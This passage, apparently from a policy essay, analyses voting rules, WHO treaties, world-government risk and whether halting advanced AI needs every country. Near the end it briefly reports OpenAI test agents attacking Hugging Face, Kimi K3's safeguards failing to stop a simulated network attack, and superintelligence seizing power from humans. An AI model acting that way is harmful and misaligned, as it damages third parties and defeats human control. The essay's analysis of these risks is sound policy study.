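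| Approvals needed | Wrongly launches a project worth −1 | Wrongly blocks a project worth +1 | Average cost if a wrong launch costs 100 | Average cost if a wrong launch costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 28.9 | 289 |
| 2 | 18.1% | 0.3% | 9.0 | 90 |
| 3 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1.6 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 18.1% | 0.23 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 57.8% | 0.29 | 0.34 |

If a wrong launch and a wrong block are equally harmful, a simple majority of three of five votes is best. Requiring four votes becomes better once a wrong launch is more than about five times as harmful as a wrong block, and unanimity becomes best only above about 149 times. If a wrong launch is 100 times as harmful, requiring five votes instead of four would prevent a few more disasters, but it would raise the share of good projects blocked from less than a fifth to more than half.

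These thresholds depend on how common bad projects are. If only one project in a hundred is bad, and launching a bad project does 100 times as much harm as blocking a good one, the rarity of bad projects almost cancels out the greater harm, and a simple majority is best again. A group that reviews only the most alarming projects should be stricter than one that reviews routine work.

The results also depend heavily on members making independent mistakes. If all five share the same error, every rule in the table will launch the bad project 15.9% of the time. If errors are independent, a larger group does not need unanimity. A group of twenty that requires sixteen votes would launch fewer than one bad project in a billion and block about 20% of good ones, whereas unanimity would block 97% of good ones. The one-in-a-billion figure is unreliable in practice because governments read the same studies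 and hire experts trained in the same places. Adding members with their own sources of evidence may improve safety more than raising the number of votes required.

Members may also stop voting on their own estimates once they know the rule. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if the other four approve. Suppose one member's estimate is −1 and it assumes the others are voting honestly. Given that estimate and four approvals, the project would be about 107 times as likely to be good as bad. The member should then vote yes, even if a wrong launch does 100 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. If everyone reasons this way, each relies on the others to be careful, and the rule is less safe than it looks. Requiring members to submit their estimates and reasons before the vote would reveal some of these doubts.

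The default outcome when a vote fails matters as much as the number of votes required. In the table, nobody may launch a project without approval. Suppose instead that launching is allowed unless four of the five members vote to forbid it. Two supporters are then enough to keep the project legal, and the chance of wrongly launching one with a value of −1 rises from 0.3% to 18.1%. Requiring a large supermajority therefore adds caution only when the vote is to permit the dangerous act, since requiring one for a ban makes it easier to go ahead.

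### Who should vote?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote among the actors able to carry out a project, because those actors are usually easy to identify. But they acknowledge that if three actors could launch a project and two favoured it, the project would go ahead even if it affected millions of other people and nearly all of them objected. The list of capable actors may also be biased. Some countries may lack a capability because they judged it too dangerous to develop, and a vote that leaves them out gives extra weight to supporters.

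They mention a third possible electorate, people competent to judge the project. This electorate suits disagreements about facts, such as whether a pathogen could escape from a certain kind of laboratory. Experts have no special claim to decide how much risk other people should bear for someone else's benefit, so the case for including those affected is strongest when interests differ.

International organisations often compromise by giving the most capable states a larger role. The IAEA's board reserves seats for the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IMO's council reserves seats for those with the largest shipping interests. Hooghe and Marks found some evidence that organisations with reserved seats or weighted votes pool more authority. Powerful states may be more willing to give up a veto if they keep a better chance of winning the vote.

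The Montreal Protocol moved the other way. UNEP's record of an amendment shows that the two-thirds majority originally had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users the most influence. The amendment replaced this requirement with the separate majorities of developing and other countries. Suppose 100 developing countries and 40 others vote. The developing countries could reach two-thirds by themselves but would still need at least 21 of the others. No single country has a veto, but neither group can impose cuts on the other.

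Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries able to carry out a geoengineering project. Four promise to obey a majority vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Excluding the fifth from the vote seems fair, since it won't make the sacrifice the others are making, and exclusion might encourage it to accept the rules. Until it does, though, excluding it would do little to make the world safer. In the model above, the fifth country would still launch a project worth −1 by itself 15.9% of the time, however strict a rule the other four adopted.

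### Weitzman's vote on cooling the planet

The five members in the calculation all want the same thing, but Weitzman designed his voting rule for countries that disagree, for example about how much solar geoengineering to use. He proposes an assembly in which each country's votes are proportional to its population. Raising the level of cooling would require three-quarters of the votes, but lowering it would require only one-quarter. An executive would carry out the decisions and penalise violators, and a court would settle disputes.

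The three-quarters figure comes from his assumption that a unit of excess cooling is three times as bad as a unit of shortfall. Each additional unit of cooling then benefits every voter who wants more by ¼ and harms every other voter by ¾, so the total benefit exceeds the total harm only if more than three-quarters of voters want more. If excess were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 90%.

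Take again the three equally populous countries that want 2, 6 and 10 units of cooling. All three would vote to go from 0 to 2. Only two would vote to go from 2 to 6, and their 67% of the votes is too few. If cooling had already reached 10 units, the country that wants 2 could lower it alone with its 33% of the votes. The level settles at 2, where the total loss is lowest.

Weitzman proves that his rule always finds the level of cooling with the lowest total loss, but only if every country's losses rise in a straight line and all countries weigh excess against shortfall in the same way. In practice, a small excess might ruin one country's harvests and barely affect another's, and the vote would count them equally per person. Weighting votes by population would also let India and China, which have more than a third of the world's people, together block any increase in cooling or order a reduction.

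He calls the proposal naïve and admits that very few international votes have been binding. He suggests that countries might ideally set the required majority before they know whether they will want geoengineering. He also thinks agreement might be slightly easier to reach than on greenhouse gases, because cooling is so cheap that countries need not first argue about who pays.

Weitzman gives no good reason for countries to join, and the free driver has the least reason to. In the example, the free driver wants 10 units and gets all of them if it acts alone. Under the voting rule it gets 2 units and suffers a loss of 2. The other two countries gain a total of 8, so they could compensate it and still come out ahead, but they would then have to argue about who pays after all.

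## What can go wrong when decisions move to a larger body?

Countries that hand a decision to a larger body risk being outvoted. They can also all vote the same way and be wrong, and their mistake then applies everywhere.

### One mistake for the whole world

Suppose ten countries each have an independent 10% chance of choosing a bad policy, and a single body choosing for all ten would have the same 10% chance.

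| | Each country decides | One body decides |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of countries with a bad policy | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that all ten have a bad policy | One in ten billion | 10% |
| Chance that at least one has a bad policy | 65% | 10% |

If a bad policy hurts only the country that chose it, the average harm is the same whether countries decide separately or one body decides for all of them. But countries that decide separately almost never all fail at once, and those that choose badly can copy those that chose well. When one body decides for everyone, countries can't see how a different policy would have worked.

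During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries could go further than WHO advised because its advice did not bind them. WHO did not advise the general public to wear masks until June 2020, months after the Czech Republic had made them compulsory. New Zealand also went further than WHO advised when it tried to eliminate the virus, according to the vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, cited in the Otago Daily Times' *Baffling back-out*.

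Separate policies lose this advantage when one country's mistake harms all the others. If any of the ten countries could release a pathogen that spreads worldwide, the last row of the table matters most, and a single body would be safer unless it was wrong more than 65% of the time. Governments might therefore agree on common rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses but make their own decisions about masks and school closures.

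### Who controls the body?

States have a reason to try to control a body with authority over every country. Powerful members can use money, staff appointments or diplomatic pressure to influence it, or write exceptions for themselves into its rules, as the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did with their vetoes.

In July 2025, US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and secretary of state Marco Rubio rejected changes to WHO's rules, partly on the grounds that they did too little about WHO's vulnerability to political influence and censorship, especially from China, according to Observador's *Estados Unidos rejeitam alterações adotadas pela OMS para combater pandemias* (2025). The complaint has some basis. Taiwan attended the World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, but China has kept it out since.

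WHO's weakness may be part of the problem, however. It cannot investigate an outbreak without the government's permission, so its officials have reason to avoid offending governments whose help they need. A right of entry would make them less dependent on that help. Leaving WHO also reduces a country's influence over it. The departure of the United States, which was WHO's largest funder, gives the remaining large members more weight.

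Powerful states can impose their rules on others even when no international body makes the decisions. Krisch found that the informal and unilateral alternatives to treaties are often markedly hierarchical. In antitrust, for example, the European Commission blocked a merger in 2001 between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that US authorities had been willing to allow. The companies needed access to the European market, so the decision stopped the merger worldwide, although no other country had a vote. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"*, note the concern that informal institutions increasingly serve a small number of powerful states. A weak country may therefore have more influence in a formal body with a bad voting rule than with no body at all.

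### The hidden cost of delay

Officials will probably be blamed if they approve a technology that kills people, but they seldom face the same anger for delaying one that would have saved lives, because few of the victims' families know that the technology could have helped. This makes regulators too cautious even when they mean well.

Suppose a new vaccine would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 1% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 100,000 people. Another year of testing would reveal the defect. Approving the vaccine now would cause 1,000 deaths on average, while 10,000 people would die during a year's wait. An official who fears blame may still wait. If a single country delays, its public can compare the results with those of neighbours that approved the vaccine sooner, but a worldwide delay would leave no country to compare with.

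Negotiators drafting a treaty on long-lasting pollutants came close to a mistake of this kind when they considered banning the insecticide DDT everywhere. Malaria researchers objected that some poor countries still needed it against mosquitoes, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 allows its use for controlling disease. South Africa had stopped spraying houses with DDT in 1996, and its reported malaria cases rose from fewer than 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government then went back to DDT, which it could do without asking anyone else, and cases fell. The changes in DDT use only partly explain the rise and fall, because the malaria parasite had also become resistant to the main drug, which South Africa replaced.

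Waiting is easier to justify when the possible harm is far larger. If the hidden defect would kill a billion people, approving the vaccine risks 10 million deaths on average, and the year of testing is clearly worthwhile. But officials can use the same reasoning to block almost anything. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis because even a small chance of catastrophe can outweigh a technology's large expected benefits. The decision then depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of killing a billion people is one in a million, the expected toll falls to 1,000 and approval is again the better choice.

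A commenter on the essay replies that Bostrom analyses worldwide surveillance rather than recommending it for every danger, and that very good vaccines or protective equipment could also deal with a biological threat. This makes excessive caution more harmful, because a body that holds back biotechnology in general may also hold back these defences.

### What authority did WHO gain?

People may also reject a body's authority because they never agreed to it. This can happen even when governments give the body very little new power, as in the recent dispute over WHO.

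The dispute concerns two agreements. The first is the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties and set out what governments must do when a disease might cross borders. Governments made more than 300 proposals to amend the regulations, but dropped many of the most ambitious before the World Health Assembly adopted amendments by consensus in June 2024. The amendments created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and arrangements to help poorer countries pay for preparation.

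Governments did not have to ratify these amendments to the International Health Regulations for them to take effect. Under Article 22 of WHO's constitution, the amendments bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, as a European Union decision reproduced by Lexaris explains. A country can therefore acquire a legal duty because its government did nothing. The International Maritime Organization also uses this procedure, called tacit consent. Some countries also require domestic approval. Germany, for example, needed a national law to approve the amendments, according to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*.

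The same ministry says that WHO's emergency recommendations remain non-binding. A government that accepts the amendments can therefore still ignore WHO's advice on closing borders or schools.

The second agreement, the Pandemic Agreement, is a treaty that the Assembly adopted in May 2025 without the United States. It is meant to improve how countries prevent pandemics and share vaccines. Its negotiators took unusual care to protect sovereignty. In a press release quoted by the Irish news site Gript, WHO said the draft gave it no authority to "direct, order, alter or prescribe national laws or policies", or to require lockdowns, vaccination or travel bans.

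### Rejections and withdrawals

Despite these limits, the United States rejected the amended regulations, arguing that governments had developed them "without adequate public input", according to a Reuters report reproduced by Mutu Pelayanan Kesehatan (2025). WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the amendments were clear about sovereignty and that WHO could not order lockdowns.

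The American position had also changed with the government. Under President Biden, the United States took part in the negotiations, and his secretary of state welcomed the result as progress. A state's consent is therefore less secure than it appears, because the next government may see its predecessor's agreement as imposed on it.

By March 2026 Italy, Israel, Argentina and New Zealand had also rejected the amendments outright. Another seven countries had rejected them because they needed more time to implement them. The remaining parties, more than 180, had accepted the amendments or let the deadline pass.

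The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026. Argentina left on 17 March, a year after giving notice. Its foreign minister said it would cooperate through regional forums and bilateral agreements while keeping control of its health policy (Channels TV, *Argentina Withdraws From World Health Organization*, 2026). According to Czubaj's *Ninguna otra medida* (2026), the Assembly took note of the decision with little fuss, hoping Argentina would return.

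In October 2026 the UN General Assembly voted on a non-binding declaration on pandemic preparedness. The Otago Daily Times' *‘Humiliating’* reports that 153 countries voted for it, the United States, Israel and Argentina voted against, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained. New Zealand objected to wording that welcomed the Pandemic Agreement, which no country could yet sign, because it wanted to protect its "sovereign decision making on health".

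Opposition on grounds of sovereignty is thus poor evidence of how much authority a body has. It can also reflect domestic politics. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, said her country abstained because one governing party was courting anti-vaccination voters. But an institution needs public support even if its critics are wrong about it. A body with the power to close laboratories or inspect factories would probably face stronger resistance than WHO has.

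### The unfinished annex

The Pandemic Agreement has stalled for a different reason. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until they finish an annex on pathogen sharing. Under the annex, governments would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in exchange for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others develop from them.

Developing countries want guaranteed access to vaccines. During Covid-19, rich countries bought most of the early supply, and some of their residents got boosters before health workers elsewhere had a first dose, Clark recalls in Radio New Zealand's *World largely unprepared if any new pandemic arises* (2026). Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to pathogen sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. But nobody can hold a company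 to a promise to share its vaccine without knowing that it used a sequence.

Negotiators missed their May 2026 target for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Member states later said they aimed to finish it in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, two years after the Assembly adopted the agreement (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 13 November 2026).

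This delay arises because governments have kept the decision, so each side can refuse terms it dislikes. A majority vote could have settled the text sooner. But the majority might have consisted of developing countries, while most vaccine makers are in the countries that would have been outvoted. Those countries could then have declined to ratify, and the annex would have covered few vaccines even if many other countries had joined.

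### A government with no outside rival

The most serious objection is that powers created to prevent one catastrophe could cause another. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) considers whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and last for a thousand years or more.

Past totalitarian governments have been relatively short-lived, and Caplan thinks succession is the main reason. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, but their successors relaxed the systems they had built. Caplan argues (Econlib, 2005) that a totalitarian state must let its future leaders see the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind its rivals. What they see can destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could shut out such influences without falling behind.

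People under a world government would also have no other country to move to, so, as the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses, they could not "vote with their feet" against its policies. East Germany lost nearly three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and emigration helped bring down its government in 1989. The worldwide surveillance Bostrom describes would also make internal resistance harder, since officers could identify the organisers of a protest before it began.

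Caplan puts the probability of such a regime arising in the next thousand years at 5%, though he admits this involves guesswork (Econlib, 2008). He lowers it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far below 50% even if a world government is established, but considers the outcome bad enough that a small risk matters.

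Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, replies that anarchy has risks as well. Neither side can win this argument by pointing to the worst case, as Caplan's figures show. He estimates that a single world government adds about 25 percentage points of risk over a thousand years. A technology with a 0.03% chance per year of ending civilisation would pose a risk of about 26% over the same period. If a world government could remove that danger completely, and the two outcomes were equally bad, the benefit and harm would roughly cancel out. The world government would do far more harm than good if the technology's annual risk were a tenth as large, and far more good than harm if it were ten times as large.

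Most proposals need far less than a world government. The nuclear inspectorate has no police or army, and it measures uranium rather than recording conversations. It could become a despotism only if member states gave it new powers. The objection about despotism is much stronger when anyone could cause the danger at home, because preventing it might require watching everyone.

### What do safeguards cost?

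**A narrow mandate** makes a body less worth capturing and less able to expand its role, but it may also leave the body without the power it needs when the danger changes. Iraq ran its secret weapons programme out of reach of inspectors, who could visit only declared sites. Similarly, because the Pandemic Agreement protects national sovereignty, WHO could not use it to make a government contain an outbreak that threatened neighbouring countries.

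An expiry date forces members to reconsider a rule that may have become harmful. But if every member must agree to renew it, each gets a new chance to refuse. If five members each have a 90% chance of agreeing, the rule has a 59% chance of surviving one renewal and about a 21% chance of surviving three. Renewal by majority would make the rule more likely to survive but would bind the minority again. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, after which a majority could extend it. In 1995 its members made it permanent. That removed the risk that it would lapse, but countries without nuclear weapons lost the chance to make their support for another renewal depend on disarmament.

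Requiring a supermajority protects members from hasty decisions but also blocks more good projects, as the voting calculation showed. It can also entrench a mistake. If four of five members must vote to lift a ban, two can keep it in place long after the danger has passed. With an expiry date, those who wanted to keep the ban would have to find the votes instead.

**Independent review** can expose errors that a body would prefer to hide. In 2021 an independent panel co-chaired by Clark concluded that WHO could have declared Covid-19 an emergency at least a week earlier than it did. By then the finding could help only with future pandemics. A court that could suspend decisions would offer more protection, but an accident might happen if a laboratory stayed open for the two months the court took to rule on an order to close it. Reviewers' independence also depends on how they are appointed.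 The World Trade Organization's appeals court stopped working in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, which required consensus.

### The right to leave

A right to leave is the strongest protection against capture and despotism, because it doesn't depend on anyone inside the body behaving well. It may also persuade cautious governments to join. But where safety depends on every capable actor complying, it lets any one of them become a holdout by leaving. If ten such actors join and each independently has a 2% chance of leaving per year, the chance that all ten are still members after ten years is about 13%.

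This calculation treats departures as random. In practice, a country is most likely to leave when the forbidden act is most attractive to it, perhaps because it has made a technical breakthrough or expects a war. It can also prepare while still a member, as North Korea did before it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Even a country that stays can use the right to leave as a veto. Suppose a country gains 3 from membership but would lose 5 from a new rule. It would rather leave than obey. If its departure would harm the other members more than the rule would help them, they will probably drop the rule, even if they have the votes to pass it. A body that formally decides by majority vote can therefore need the consent of all its most important members in practice.

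Negotiators can make leaving an agreement slower or more expensive. A long notice period gives the other members time to respond, as long as the departing country cannot finish its preparations before the period ends. Negotiators can also require the country to return equipment and materials it obtained as a member. But somebody must enforce these conditions against a country that has decided it no longer needs the agreement. When the United States joined WHO in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid what it owed for the current financial year. It left in January 2026 with $260 million in unpaid dues, according to Qazinform's *Argentina formally withdraws from WHO* (2026).

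## Does restraining advanced AI require every country?

Some dangers of AI shrink as more developers take precautions, but preventing others might require restraint from every developer able to cause them. Proposals for a worldwide halt rest mainly on the danger that a superintelligence escapes human control, because a single developer anywhere might cause this.

### Which dangers could one developer cause?

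*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes five ways AI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. The five dangers differ in whose restraint matters most.

| Danger | Whose restraint matters most |
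|---|---|
| AI systems pursue goals of their own and take power from humans | Every developer able to build such a system |
| A person or group uses AI to dominate or attack others | Everyone able to build or release such a system |
| A country starts a war to stop a rival from building AGI | The rivals |
| Rapid advances disrupt one part of society after another until it collapses | The developers that set the pace |
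| People gradually hand power to AI systems to keep up with competitors | The main competitors |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the first danger with a draft treaty that would be stricter than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Several countries have built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty without causing a nuclear war, but a single superintelligence could be enough to destroy humanity.

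Accidents with less powerful systems are different because their harms add up. If AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cause occasional security breaches, each company that adopts better controls reduces the total harm, even if others do nothing.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face fended off the attack, though The Decoder reports that this took real effort and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's failure affected a company that had no say in OpenAI's precautions, and an internet attack can reach a company abroad just as easily. But Hugging Face recovered, so the attack is poor evidence that AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

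Partial restraint may do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker needs only one capable model. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies asked Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to attack.

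Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If nine of ten developers restrict access to a dangerous capability and the tenth releases an open model that has it, attackers everywhere can use it. Restraint by the other nine only delays attackers until that release.

The risk of concentrated power depends mostly on whether the leading developers hold back. Scher and colleagues fear that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. A developer far behind poses little of this danger until the leaders stop and let it catch up.

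### What would a partial halt achieve?

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They want the United States and China to lead a halt, possibly lasting decades, until developers can build superintelligence safely. They think nobody knows how to solve the alignment problem of making such a system reliably do what people intend.

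They argue for including every country because any left out would keep developing advanced AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

These figures are for catching up with today's best models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from those models to superintelligence. Suppose American companies would need three more years. If they stop and a Chinese company six months behind continues at the same speed, it reaches superintelligence in three and a half years, so the halt causes a delay of six months. If the Chinese company can go only half as fast once it has nobody to follow, it needs six months to catch up and then six more years, so the delay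 is three and a half years.

There is some reason to expect a follower to slow down if the leader halts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that Chinese companies could not keep up without American help. An American halt might therefore gain more than six months. It would gain less if a rival stole the leading models, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot currently prevent theft by a determined state.

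### How far behind are other developers?

Researchers usually measure China's lag as the time since American models first scored as well as the best Chinese models do now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours puts the lag at six and a half months. The six-month estimate for an American halt is therefore about right as a measure of the current gap.

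Results for individual models vary more. CAISI (2026), the American testing body, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind. The model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of them were unpublished, which makes it harder for developers to prepare. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

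Kimi K3 also looked much stronger on some tests than on others. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest American models at front-end coding, or building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American testers published results for 41 tasks in exploiting flaws in browser software. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did in an average of 20 tasks.

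A small difference in scores can also mean a long delay. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. A gap of 2.7 points takes about five months to close if the best score rises by half a percentage point a month, but more than two years if it rises by a tenth of a point a month.

Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). The Council on Foreign Relations says American companies may also pull ahead by using AI to develop their next models.

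Open-weight models have been gaining on closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that they have been four months behind on average since January 2026. In cyber capabilities, the British institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

None of these comparisons tests the second estimate, that a joint American and Chinese halt would last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Open-weight models could shorten that period, because a third country could start from a model only a few months behind the frontier instead of training its own. The draft treaty would therefore also limit further training of existing models. A third country would still need a lot of computing power to go beyond existing models.

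### How many countries could build it?

Very few countries can train the most advanced models today, because developers need thousands of specialised chips and almost all of the best ones come from a single supply chain. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, writes in Persuasion that the American company Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to make them. The largest data centres use as much power as small cities, so satellites can find them.

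A country without AI chips cannot build advanced AI, whether or not it signs a treaty. The draft treaty would therefore deny chips to countries that don't join, and its members could use sanctions or stronger measures against any country that tried to build a superintelligence anyway. Even this proposal for a worldwide halt does not need every country's consent, as long as each one either holds back or lacks the means.

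*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. More companies mean more chances that one will break the rules. But a single government has authority over all the Chinese companies, so the number of governments that must agree stays small. Beijing might not be able to enforce a halt, however, since some Chinese factories produced CFC-11 illegally.

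Taiwan would be hard to include in an agreement because China would not treat it as a separate state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections through a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Controls on new sales also don't cover the chips a country already owns, and neither the United States nor China would believe the other's claim to have declared all of them. The draft treaty gives members 120 days to move every large group of chips into facilities that inspectors can visit. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.

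### How long would the limits work?

The draft treaty sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. These limits are strict, since between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict this before training it.

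At full speed, 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small group with unmonitored chips would therefore struggle to train a banned model in secret.

But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. The banned level, 10²⁴ operations, is a hundred times the monitored level, 10²². Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. At that rate, after about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3), 10²² operations could produce what takes 10²⁴ today. The same 16 chips could then do in a week what would now take them two years, and no one would have to report it.

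The result depends heavily on the rate, which is uncertain. Threefold is a historical average, and progress sometimes comes in leaps. The same researchers estimated that one invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), cut the required operations about 7.2-fold. The table shows how long the hundredfold margin would last at different rates, with and without another leap of that size.

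| Annual fall in the operations needed | Margin lasts | Margin lasts after one 7.2-fold leap |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 3.8 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 2.4 years |
| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

The past rate comes from years when researchers could publish freely and run ever larger experiments. A halt would probably slow them down, and the draft treaty would also ban research that makes advanced AI more efficient. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. This would be harder than monitoring data centres because a researcher can work on an idea without leaving much trace. An entirely different approach to AI might also need far fewer chips from the start.

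Superintelligence does not necessarily arrive when the margin runs out. Nobody knows how much computing it would take. If it took 10²⁸ operations with today's methods (an arbitrary figure) and that requirement fell threefold each year, it would reach the banned level in 8.4 years and the monitored level in 12.6.

Governments could also lower the limits as methods improve, but they would have to monitor more and more computers. If better methods cut the computing needed a hundredfold, the monitored level would have to drop to 10²⁰ operations, which one H100 can perform in little more than a day. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. Miotti fears that terrorists and other small groups might by then be able to build a superintelligence. A few governments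 could have contained the danger earlier, but there would now be many potential holdouts.

### Would restraint hand the lead to a rival?

Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. The treaty's opponents consider this a decisive objection. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says the United States is only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". He also argues that, unlike in the Cold War, nobody could check whether China was keeping its word. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

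His claim about verification is too strong for large data centres, which governments can find and inspect, but more persuasive for research and for small, hidden groups of chips.

China also wants the United States to move first. A social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules applied equally to its own companies. Much the same dispute over who should go first helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

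Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development, but he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. With a lead of seven months, American companies could spend 43 months on work that would otherwise take 36, a slowdown of about 16%. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would feel large enough for Americans to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

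Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume, then revise them.

| What happens | Payoff to one country, on the racing view | Payoff after their revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

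On the racing view, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Under the revised payoffs, it does best when neither races, so it faces an assurance game. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the one-third figure is illustrative.

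They give three main reasons for the changes. A race by both countries is worse than it looks because each would neglect safety. If AI advances twice as fast, for instance, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next. Winning alone is worth less because a small lead may not let a country dominate its rivals, who could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Mutual restraint is worth more because countries could also cooperate on reducing the dangers.

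If the rival holds back, the first two reasons make holding back as good as racing. Only the third makes it better, and it depends on cooperation that countries have not yet achieved. Even with the revised payoffs, a country does better to race if its rival is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to do so. They wrote in 2025 that the two countries were not yet in a real race, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced AI and many leading models were open to everyone. By September 2026, the Associated Press was describing both countries as seeking a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is most useful while each government can still influence what the other does.

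### Is the danger real enough?

The case for a worldwide halt also depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts see around a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These are opinions about systems that do not yet exist, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody can have decisive evidence about how hard such systems would be to control until someone builds them.

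A 10% chance of extinction would justify very burdensome precautions. If the chance is one in 100,000, a halt that delayed new medicines for decades could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. Scher and colleagues reply that uncertainty is a reason to stop early, because a government that waits for proof may act too late. Their argument is strong if the chance is anywhere near 10%, but it is not evidence that the chance is that high.

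### Could defence or deterrence replace an agreement?

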